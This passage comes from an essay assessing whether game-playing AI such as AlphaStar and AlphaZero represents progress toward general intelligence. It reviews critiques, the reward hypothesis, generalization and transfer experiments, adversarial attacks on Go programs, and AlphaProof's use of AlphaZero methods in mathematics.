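A more efficient AlphaStar would not satisfy Dreyfus. He borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the belief that AI has been moving along a continuum since the first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress toward the goal. His brother Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress toward landing on the moon.

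Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this fallacy is one reason AI research keeps going through cycles of optimism and disappointment. In the examples she collected, admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and others described OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. DeepMind similarly described AlphaStar as “a step forward” in its mission. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

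Mitchell also warns against judging a machine's progress by how hard its task is for people. Perception and conversation come easily to people but have been very hard for machines, while chess and Go turned out to be relatively easy for machines. When DeepMind researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains, she asked for whom it was challenging. StarCraft II's difficulty for human players is likewise a poor guide to how close a program that masters it is to general intelligence.

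AlphaStar's rank doesn't show whether its methods would keep working for broader abilities. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a little closer to the moon, but it can climb no further than the top. A small rocket that rose to the same height would be a much better start, though height alone wouldn't show the difference. This is a good reason not to treat a win as progress toward AGI without further evidence, but it doesn't show that the methods can't contribute to AGI.

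GPT-3 shows how hard it is to tell in advance whether a system is a step toward general ability. In 2021, Mitchell listed it with Deep Blue and Watson, neither of which led to a general system. But OpenAI developed ChatGPT from the same line of models, and two years later Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in the general column of their grid, though only at level 1. People still disagree about whether such models lead to AGI, but the models can do a much wider range of tasks than anything that grew out of Deep Blue.

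### Whether reward is enough

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and his team also developed AlphaStar. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its abilities all serve to maximise reward, which gives a reason to think that progress from games to general intelligence might be continuous after all. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose and remember hiding places, and bluff other animals that might steal them. It needs no separate goals for perception, memory and social intelligence, because getting enough food requires all three.

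Silver and colleagues use AlphaZero as their example from AI. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems. AlphaZero learned to handle all of these together, and its only reward came at the end of each game, 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment. They conjecture that an agent that can learn effectively by trial and error would develop general intelligence in a rich enough environment, and that many different rewards would produce similar abilities.

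If they are right, one would expect AlphaStar to be narrow. StarCraft II requires an agent to scout, manage an economy and control an army, so an agent rewarded for winning learns to do those things. The game doesn't require conversation, and AlphaStar can't converse. To get a broader agent, one would keep the method and make the environment richer. This argument supports using the game to develop methods, but it gives no reason to expect skill at StarCraft II to carry over to anything else.

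AlphaStar also fits the theory less well than AlphaZero does. In DeepMind's short experiment without human games, the agent trained on reward alone and played far worse than the game's very easy opponent. Silver and colleagues allow for innate knowledge, noting that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. One could treat what AlphaStar learned from human games as knowledge of this kind. But Silver and colleagues don't specify how much an agent may know in advance before reward no longer counts as enough.

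An early critic, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the claim so vague that it was almost meaningless. The article criticises Silver and colleagues for offering no specific evidence and only repeating that known abilities are consistent with reward maximisation. That seems fair for the main hypothesis, which concerns how abilities “can be understood”, because with some ingenuity one can understand nearly any ability as serving some reward. *Reward is not enough* (2022) accepts that reinforcement learning works well in a limited class of applications, but concludes that reward maximisation doesn't explain what we observe about intelligence and is an unhelpful framework for studying it.

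Other critics doubt that a single number can represent everything an agent should care about, an objection made in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). The problem hardly matters in StarCraft II, where a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. But a household robot might have to balance keeping the kitchen clean against keeping a child safe, and someone would have to decide how much risk to the child is acceptable for a cleaner kitchen. Silver and colleagues had argued that one reward can combine several goals by weighting them. That is possible, but the designer still has to choose the weights.

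*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current situation. For example, suppose an agent passes through two doorways in turn, can keep left or right at each, and has the task of keeping to the same side both times. If the rewards are a for left and b for right at the first doorway, and c for left and d for right at the second, the two consistent routes earn a + c and b + d, and the two mixed routes earn a + d and b + c. Each pair of routes earns a + b + c + d in total, so the consistent routes can't both earn more than the mixed ones. The problem disappears if the second reward can depend on the first choice.

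This result limits an older idea of Richard Sutton, one of Silver's three co-authors, that reward can express all goals and purposes. It is less of a problem for Silver and colleagues' claim that reward is enough for intelligence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines Sutton's idea, treats the two claims as separate. The claim about intelligence would hold if some reward in some rich environment led to general abilities, even if no Markov reward could express certain other tasks.

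Whether an agent could learn those abilities is much less certain. If only an intelligent agent can get the maximum reward in an environment, any agent that gets it must be intelligent, almost by definition, but trial and error may never find the behaviour that earns it. Silver and colleagues leave this open and allow that a good enough agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered yet.

### Learning without human data

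By 2025, the broadest AI systems had learned mainly from human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledge that this approach has given language models "a sweeping level of generality", but they predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they also argue that progress from human data alone is slowing. In *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Crouse (2025) reports that the essay comes from a forthcoming MIT Press book and builds on DeepMind's work on AlphaProof.

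This partly vindicates game research, because AlphaGo and AlphaStar went beyond their human data through trial and error. But trial and error did not make either agent broadly capable. Language models got their breadth from human data, and Silver and Sutton would have to show that experience can extend or replace it.

*Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) describes a talk that year in which Sutton made the case for learning from experience. He showed a video of a baby crawling around and examining toys, and said that language models can't generate new knowledge this way. The baby does learn by exploring, but it doesn't start from nothing. If Chollet is right about Core Knowledge, it already expects objects to hold together and continue to exist, and it will soon learn a great deal from what other people tell it.

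Silver is now trying to build AI that learns without human data. He left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. Fortune (2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe. EQT, an investor, describes the company's goal in *Current Portfolio* as a “superlearner” that would work everything out for itself, from basic movements to major intellectual advances. Sequoia, another investor, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pre-training or imitation and will learn from the consequences of its actions in a world built to teach it.

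These are promotional descriptions, and the money shows only that investors find the idea promising. But the goal is stricter than anything DeepMind attempted with AlphaStar, which never got far in StarCraft II without human games. The goal is also specific enough that the company could fail to reach it. One complication is that designers will have to decide what the system's training world contains and in what order the system encounters it. They could put a lot of human knowledge into those decisions without supplying any human examples.

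### What experiments could settle

Experiments can test whether a particular agent generalises and whether a particular method keeps working as tasks become broader. They cannot show that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills, because that is a decision about how to use a word. They also cannot refute the first-step fallacy, which is a warning about a bad inference.

Chollet proposed a way to turn games into a test of general ability. An independent examiner takes a game that an agent has been trained to play and creates several variants that the developers have not seen. Each variant must require new ways of playing, because new levels of the same game would test only local generalisation. The agent's score depends on how much practice it needs to reach a set level in each variant and how much the variant differs from the original. Chollet suggests, for example, taking an agent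 trained on Dota 2 and measuring how quickly it learns similar games, such as League of Legends.

For AlphaStar, the examiner might add a fourth race with unfamiliar units and have both the trained agent and an untrained one learn to play it. If the trained agent needed a tenth as much practice as the untrained one, its skill would have transferred to a useful extent. If it needed about as much, Chollet's view of the original result would look right. Human players learning the same race would be a fairer comparison than the 10,000 hours, because nobody would have practised with it before. The test would also bear on the argument about the league. If AlphaStar won mainly because it had seen something like every situation before, its play should get much worse as the new race differs more from the old ones.

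Chollet also created a test called ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from about three examples. (A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games.) He expected a system that solved the puzzles as well as people do to be useful for a wide range of human tasks, but he called this highly speculative and said it might prove as wrong as Newell's hopes for chess. So ARC needs the same kind of evidence he asks for with games, that systems which do better on the test also do better at other tasks.

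The conjecture about reward is harder to test. Researchers could train agents in increasingly rich environments, without directly rewarding memory, language or cooperation, and check whether these abilities appear. They could then repeat the experiment with different rewards, since Silver and colleagues expect many rewards to lead to similar abilities. To test the claims about experience, they could train one system with human data and another without it, using the same computing power, and compare them on tasks that neither had practised.

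Positive results would be impressive, but a defender could always explain away negative ones by saying that the environment was too simple, the agent too small or the algorithm not yet good enough. Researchers could partly prevent this by stating in advance which environment should be rich enough and which abilities they expect to see in it.

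## How game-playing agents cope with unfamiliar opponents, levels and tasks

A trained agent's skill might carry over only to situations similar to its training, or also to very different ones. An opponent with a strange strategy is the smallest change, because the game stays the same. New levels and altered rules are larger changes, and a different game is larger still. AlphaStar's public matches tested only how it coped with opponents, but researchers have tested other game-playing agents on the larger changes.

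### AlphaStar against unusual play

Players who studied AlphaStar's games in 2019 found some strange weaknesses. Raza Sekha, a professional who plays as RazerBlader, said the program was impressive but had lost one game to an unorthodox army of only air units. Joshua Hayward, then the UK's top player, was a little disappointed and said it often didn't make the most efficient strategic decisions. One loss is weak evidence, since people also lose to plans they didn't expect, but it raises the question of whether AlphaStar inferred its opponents' plans or had only learned habits that usually won.

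*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AlphaStar relied on habits. Its author, who had watched a lot of StarCraft II, credited DeepMind with getting reinforcement learning (RL) to work at all in such a large game. AlphaStar had to learn concepts such as staying out of an enemy unit's range, and the author thought this took breakthroughs beyond those needed for Go and Atari games. But it lacked strategy. It had a few solid plans for each race and controlled its units superbly, but it hardly seemed to react to what the opponent was planning.

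The author blamed the way the league produces good play. A human player considering an early attack may reason that her opponent could slip past her army and raid her base, so she leaves some soldiers at home. In the league, agents that left their base undefended would lose to an agent that had learned to raid it, and training would then favour leaving soldiers behind. The resulting behaviour could look the same, but the league prepares an agent only for plans that some other agent has tried. The author thought exploring as many plans as people do might take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.

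The recordings partly supported this. The position of any one building hardly matters, but the layout of a whole base can decide a battle fought there, and AlphaStar's layouts were poor. In one game, its Terran agent walled in its own new units with factories. Terran buildings can fly out of the way, but the agent instead destroyed one of the factories and began to rebuild it before the units could get out.

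The author also thought the Zerg agents' weaknesses affected the rest of the league. Playing Zerg well depends on scouting and reacting, but these agents had settled on early attacks that any opponent who expects them can easily stop. As a result, the Terran and Protoss agents never practised against a Zerg opponent that was strong late in the game.

Readers checked some of these claims. One traced the factory game to an agent from the middle of training, so the final agent may not have made that mistake. Another had said that AlphaStar never scouted enemy buildings, but withdrew that claim after watching an interview in which Vinyals and TLO showed it doing so. According to this reader, the two also said that AlphaStar was worse at scouting than at other things.

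AlphaStar soon did better than the author had expected. At BlizzCon in 2019, it won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, and the author withdrew a suggestion that DeepMind had given up on beating the best players. But the game it lost fitted the original argument. Playing Terran, AlphaStar kept building units that are good against an early Zerg attack, even while Serral's late-game army was destroying them. One viewer thought that Beastyqt, who beat AlphaStar 7–3 at the same event, had largely figured it out by the end. That would also fit the argument, but it is only one person's impression.

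### Whether training could find causal reasoning

The post's broadest claim is that known kinds of reinforcement learning could never produce genuine causal reasoning (thinking of the form "if I did X, they could do Y"), only behaviour that matches it, at great expense. One commenter asked what "genuine" meant and argued that, because causal reasoning is a kind of computation, a training process that keeps making small improvements to a network could eventually find it.

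The commenter's example was the network in AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go at a professional level even without looking ahead and copes with positions that never came up in training. It's hard to see how a list of fixed responses could do that. On this view, the two big remaining questions are how large a network would have to be to compete with a human, and whether it could learn by copying people rather than by trial and error. The commenter guessed that it would need between a trillion and a quadrillion weights, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million.

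The author answered that AlphaGo Zero relied partly on a search through possible moves that its designers had built in, and that such a search is impossible in a game as large as StarCraft II. The commenter replied that searching during training might make learning ten times faster but didn't change what a network could learn.

They were closer than they first seemed. The author accepted that reinforcement learning might find such reasoning in principle, but expected this to be impractical without a new kind of network. The recordings can't settle this. They provide evidence that one network of a particular size handled some plans badly after 44 days of training, but they don't show what a network a thousand times larger would do.

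### Simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, the commenter's example, researchers have found that a program far better than any human can fail in situations that an amateur can handle. That should not happen if training reliably finds the reasoning that good play requires.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In training, the attacking programs could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but in a game they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

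Their best attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then captures it. The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. When KataGo searched 4,096 steps for each move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker still won 1,007 of 1,052 games. When KataGo searched ten million steps, the attacker won 72% of games. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. The trick also works on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

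Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the training games from positions that contain such rings. The second was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes images differently. The resulting programs resisted the attacks they had trained against, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

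| Program attacked | Repair | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Version from the nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The 91% came from a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, while the other attackers used variations on the ring. People can hardly tell these variations apart and defend against all of them about equally well, but learning about one variation didn't prepare KataGo for the next. The attacker that beat the version from the nine rounds needed less than 5% of the computing power used to create that version. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the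 attacks on KataGo as examples of imperfections in agents trained this way.

This supports the LessWrong author on one point, since an agent can be superhuman on average and still lose to a simple plan that its training didn't cover. It doesn't show that no training could prevent such losses. With the type of network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an agent whose only opponent is its equal has little reason to explore. AlphaStar's league was meant to solve that problem with exploiters. But the nine rounds of attack and defence worked on a similar principle and still left KataGo vulnerable to a new attacker. AlphaStar may well have had weaknesses that its exploiters missed too.

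### New levels of the same game

Even within StarCraft II, AlphaStar needed a separate network for each race and played on only four maps. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of this kind of AI, said in October 2019 that the field had struggled to make such techniques work outside the laboratory. He didn't see AlphaStar as progress in that direction. This is difficult partly because real conditions keep changing, and an agent that must retrain after each change is of limited use.

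Simpler games make it possible to measure how well practice on some levels prepares an agent for others. At OpenAI, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. A program generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they like. The team trained agents on different numbers of levels, for 256 million steps each, and then tested them on new levels with no further training. These are the results for the larger of their two main networks:

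| Levels in training | Success on those levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 8,000 | 98% | 97% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 levels, the agent looked like an expert on those levels but failed a third of new ones. With 8,000 training levels, the gap between its performance on familiar and new levels had nearly closed. The smaller network solved only 88% of new levels even after training on 16,000. In another of the team's games, where the agent navigated random mazes, closing the gap took between 64,000 and 128,000 training mazes.

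*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap, and larger networks generalised better. The team also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game, and in most of the games the agents became competent at the first several levels. Tests with the levels in random order showed that these agents had learned “almost nothing” that applied more widely.

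So an agent can learn something more general than a list of moves if its training is varied enough. But 10,000 levels is a lot of training for a game that a child could learn in a few. The new levels also had the same rules, goals and kinds of obstacle as the training levels, so this is a modest form of generalisation.

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) describes many existing generalization methods as unreliable. It reports significantly better results on Procgen games with a network that learns to ignore irrelevant relations between objects.

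Measuring progress is harder than it looks. Researchers usually report the generalisation gap:

gap = average score on training levels − average score on new levels

The generalization gap is the difference between an agent's scores on its training levels and on new ones. It is about zero for an agent that has mastered the game, but also for one that has learned nothing. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) therefore compared agents with random play on the same levels. After training on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, the agents clearly beat random play on new levels in five games. In two others they scored higher on average, but the results varied too much to be sure they were better.

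In the eighth game, Heist, the agents scored 2.88 on new levels, below the 3.15 scored by random play. With about three times as much training, their score on the training levels reached 6.94, nearly double that of random play, but their score on new levels didn't improve.

The result can also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Its network gives each action a probability, and the agent can either pick an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In a game called Miner, the same trained networks scored five times as high as random play with the first method and about half as high with the second.

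Keshari, an independent researcher with little computing power, used 8 million training steps in the main runs, while Cobbe and colleagues recommend 25 million for the easy versions of these games. The experiment is therefore more useful as a warning about how to read such scores than as a measure of what the best agents could do in 2026.

### Altered versions of the same game

New levels keep a game's rules and general look. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) changed the game itself. (This is Tom Silver, not DeepMind's David Silver.) At the American company Vicarious, they trained agents on ordinary Breakout and then, without further training, had them play versions in which the paddle was a few pixels higher, a wall stood in the middle of the screen, the target kept moving, or the agent had to keep three balls in the air.

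"Schema Networks" compared A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning method, with the paper's own Schema Network. A3C learns which action to take in a given situation. A Schema Network learns small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and plans backward from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The Schema Network needs a list of objects rather than a picture, so one version of A3C received similar information.

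| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C with object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 at ordinary Breakout, so raising the paddle didn't lower its score. Kansky and colleagues didn't report how well A3C played the ordinary game, so it's impossible to say how much skill it lost. A3C may never have played very well, because it trained for only 200,000 frames, while 200 million later became common in Atari research. The experiment is better evidence that a model of cause and effect helps than that A3C had learned nothing general.

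A much larger experiment avoided some of these problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made more than 200 variations of 33 Atari games by altering each game's memory as it ran. Most variations were meant to be easier than the original games. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars.

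They used easier games because a drop in score on a harder one might only reflect the difficulty. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier work had found that agents learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. Such an agent plays very well until the opponent stands still, a change that should make the game easier.

Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent, most of which other researchers had trained, on about 30 variations of 17 games. Every kind did worse than on the original games. They also recruited about 130 people, who each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a variation for 15. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in one and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost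 more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard agents lost more. These agents had all trained for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed.

The contrast is large, but the study's design exaggerates it. For the comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues chose variations that most agents played badly and that the researchers expected people to play well, so these 15 games are not a fair sample. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents could not. IMPALA had started so far above expert human players that its average score over the wider set of variations was still higher than theirs, even after a large drop.

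Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped well with changes of colour, and one type that also used simple decision rules lost only about 20% overall. This agrees with what Kansky and colleagues found eight years earlier. AlphaStar also received a list of units, which may have protected it from superficial changes. But most object-based agents did much worse when the gameplay changed, so the list alone wouldn't have prepared AlphaStar for new rules.

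### Reusing a trained network on another game

To test transfer between games, researchers copy all or part of a trained network into a new agent, which then practises a second game. They have done this many times with Atari games, and the results are mixed.

Some early results were encouraging. *Actor-Mimic* (2015) trained one network on several games before giving it a new one. In Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball, this earlier practice saved up to 5 million frames of training, or about four days on the hardware of the time. It helped only a little in Krull and Road Runner, and not at all in Gopher. In Robotank, it even seemed to slow learning, possibly because that was the only game with a first-person view.

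Training on a single earlier game has less predictable results. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020) reports 111 experiments with only three games. The benefit varied widely and often depended on which game came first. Agents generally did better when the copied parts of the network kept learning than when those parts were frozen.

*On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks* (2021) measures how training on one game affects learning another, across ten games, with a score that is positive when the earlier game helped and negative when it hurt. Training on Boxing before Fishing Derby scored 0.55, while the reverse order scored −0.89. With one of the two learning methods, Fishing Derby was the only one of nine target games where every earlier game helped, while every earlier game hurt learning in Pong and Bank Heist.

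A recent set of results has the same pattern. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compares agents that first trained on another game for 10 million steps with agents that started from nothing. These are the final scores for DQN, the method behind DeepMind's early Atari results:

| First game | Second game | Score from nothing | Score after the first game |
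|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.8 | 12.7 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.3 | 19.3 |

Pong and Breakout both involve hitting a ball with a paddle, but the gains from training on one before the other were small compared with the variation in the scores. Training on Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at rows of aliens, helped more with Breakout than training on Pong did, but it halved the score at Pong. Another common method, PPO, benefited less than DQN.

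When the agents trained on the first game for 200 million steps instead of 10 million, the earlier practice mostly made no difference or did harm. The researchers suspect loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. If they are right, mastering a game can make an agent a worse starting point for the next one, which would be the reverse of the chess champion's experience. AlphaStar trained for far longer than 10 million steps, but its network and learning method were different, so the result may not apply to it.

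These experiments are a hard test of transfer partly because an Atari agent has only the screen to learn from, and two games that seem alike to a person may have little in common as patterns of pixels. A trained StarCraft II agent might transfer better to another strategy game if both games supplied similar lists of units. Even so, none of the agents in these experiments came close to transferring skills between similar games as well as people do.

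### Games that change their rules

In all these tests, the change happens between training and testing. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, instead propose games whose rules can change at any moment without warning. In one example, an agent is playing chess when the rook starts to move like a bishop or a king, so what it has learned about the value of a rook is now wrong. In another, an agent that knows backgammon suddenly has to play checkers with the remaining pieces.

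"Knightian uncertainty" is a term from economics for situations with no basis for calculating probabilities. Someone rolling dice knows the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, but a player in one of these games doesn't even know what the possible rules are. Formally, Samothrakis and colleagues require that the effects of actions, the rewards, and the available actions and observations can all change abruptly.

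They think games have lost their place in AGI research because programs have beaten one game after another without coming close to general intelligence. In their view, even general game playing competitions, where a program has to play many games, don't solve this problem. The programs nearly always get a working model of each game in which they can try out moves, which removes much of the difficulty. They argue that in the real world, nobody supplies such a model and unexpected things happen all the time.

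One proposed practical test has two levels of difficulty. At the first, an agent trained on standard chess would face variants with a random starting position, a different board or new pieces. At the second, after training on such variants, it would have to play poker or backgammon, given only five to ten demonstration games and no model of the rules.

This practical version is less demanding than the idea behind it, because an agent that gets demonstrations has advance notice and some data. The test also needs a human comparison. Someone who knew only chess might also play poker poorly after ten demonstrations, and without knowing how poorly, researchers couldn't tell whether an agent failed because it was narrow or because the task was impossible. The paper is a proposal and reports no results from agents playing such games.

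*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes experiments on a limited version of the problem. The researchers trained agents by self-play, mostly on very small forms of poker, then had an adversary remove some of their available actions. The agents were brittle across seven games and five learning methods. In one family of poker games, the adversary's removals had 2.2 times the effect of random ones when the game had 50 possible states, and 4.8 times when it had 5,531.

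The agents did not recover with further training. Part of the loss was probably unavoidable, because an adversary that removes a player's best options would hurt a perfect player too. Comparing the agents with the best possible play under the same restrictions would show how much of the loss came from failing to adapt.

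## Methods from game research used outside games

A trained agent's skill rarely transfers even from one game to another, but its developers can use the same method to train a new agent on a different problem. DeepMind has done this several times. Its researchers sometimes name the algorithm they reused, but in other cases the link to games is little more than a comparison that someone drew afterwards.

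### How a proof becomes a game

The best-documented case is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements. Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) supports him, describing AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. Thomas Hubert, Julian Schrittwieser and David Silver worked on both systems.

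AlphaProof uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. To prove a statement, a user gives Lean a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what is known and what remains to be shown, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow logically.

| | Go | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stones on the board | What is known and what remains to be shown |
| Move | Placing a stone | A tactic, written as a line of text |
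| Referee | The rules of Go | Lean |
| Win | More territory than the opponent | A complete proof that Lean accepts |
| Reward | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | −1 for every tactic |

Each tactic subtracts a point, so the agent learns to find short proofs. Suppose it has to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. It can assume P and Q, split the goal into proving Q and proving P, and then prove each part in one step. This takes four tactics, but AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, so the proof scores −3. A proof that makes the same assumption and then finishes with one tactic scores −2. Hubert and colleagues chose the longest branch over the total because it encourages the agent to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

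AlphaProof has no opponent, but when it splits a goal into parts, it must prove every part, much as a Go player needs an answer to every reply the opponent could make.

A network with three billion weights suggests promising tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. As in AlphaZero, a search uses these suggestions to try sequences of tactics. The network then learns from what the search found, which gives the next search better suggestions.

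AlphaZero could start every game from the same position and generate the rest by self-play. Mathematics has no such starting position, so AlphaProof needed something new, an enormous supply of problems. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation that turns a true statement into a false one is useful, because AlphaProof practises disproving statements as well as proving them.

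Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof began with a lot of human knowledge. Its network first learned to predict the next piece of text in about 300 billion pieces of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Hubert and colleagues call the text prediction an essential foundation for what followed, so AlphaProof owes a good deal to language modelling as well as to game research.

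### The 2024 Olympiad and what followed

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem competition for secondary school students. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

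AlphaProof proved three of the five problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It did not solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. AlphaGeometry 2, another DeepMind program, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. AlphaProof used those days to generate variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on them. Hubert and colleagues measured how much this extra training helped on past problems from the IMO and the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

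| Method and computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one chip | 33% | 28% |
| Search, 12 hours on one chip | 44% | 39% |
| Practice on variants, 500 chip-days | 58% | 56% |

Searching 360 times longer raised the share of solved problems by about 11 percentage points. Practicing on variants of the problems added about 15 more, but took 1,000 times as much computing power as the long search. Both halves of AlphaZero's method, search and learning from the search results, were therefore useful outside games, though they required a great deal of computing power.

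Google DeepMind (2024) mentioned AGI when it announced the result, but not when it announced AlphaStar. Like AlphaStar, though, AlphaProof is a narrow system. It can only prove or disprove statements in Lean, and it relied on people and other programs for part of its Olympiad score.

Other systems soon did better. In 2025, a version of Gemini with a mode called Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO. Hassabis says its approach was inspired by AlphaGo but doesn't explain how. Yi Tay, a DeepMind researcher, said on the podcast Latent Space that someone with no knowledge of a field could now win a gold medal with a language model. He also described models that attempt a problem and train on their attempts after a check. AlphaProof learns in much the same way, using Lean to check its attempts.

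*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) calls AlphaProof the pioneer among agents that write proofs in Lean and describes several successors from other organisations. Harmonic's Aristotle also reached the gold standard in 2025 and still uses the kind of tree search that AlphaGo used. Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to use outside tools, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

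Of these systems, Aristotle has the clearest technical link to game research. The others work on the same task as AlphaProof, but that alone doesn't show that their methods came from it.

### Video compression and faster algorithms

DeepMind also applied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, to video compression. AlphaZero needs the rules of a game to look ahead, whereas MuZero learns its own model of what each move will lead to. MuZero had already done very well at chess, Go, shogi and Atari games. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) applied it to rate control, a problem that video services face constantly.

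A video encoder has to divide a target file size among the frames. If a clip shows a person talking and then cuts to sports highlights, an encoder that uses too many bits on the talking will make the fast action look poor. Each choice affects the later ones, as in a game. MuZero's moves are numbers from 0 to 255, each of which sets how coarsely to compress the next frame.

The training set-up closely followed the original MuZero, but the reward was new. Mandhane and colleagues had first tried the usual approach of subtracting a penalty when the file was too big. It worked badly, partly because no single penalty suited every video. They then had the agent compete with its own past results on the same video:

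reward = sgn(P − P<sub>past</sub>) × [both within target] − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(O<sub>past</sub>, 0))

P is the picture quality of the new attempt, and O is how much its size exceeds the target. P<sub>past</sub> and O<sub>past</sub> are running averages from earlier attempts. The function sgn gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The bracket is 1 if both sizes are within the target and 0 otherwise.

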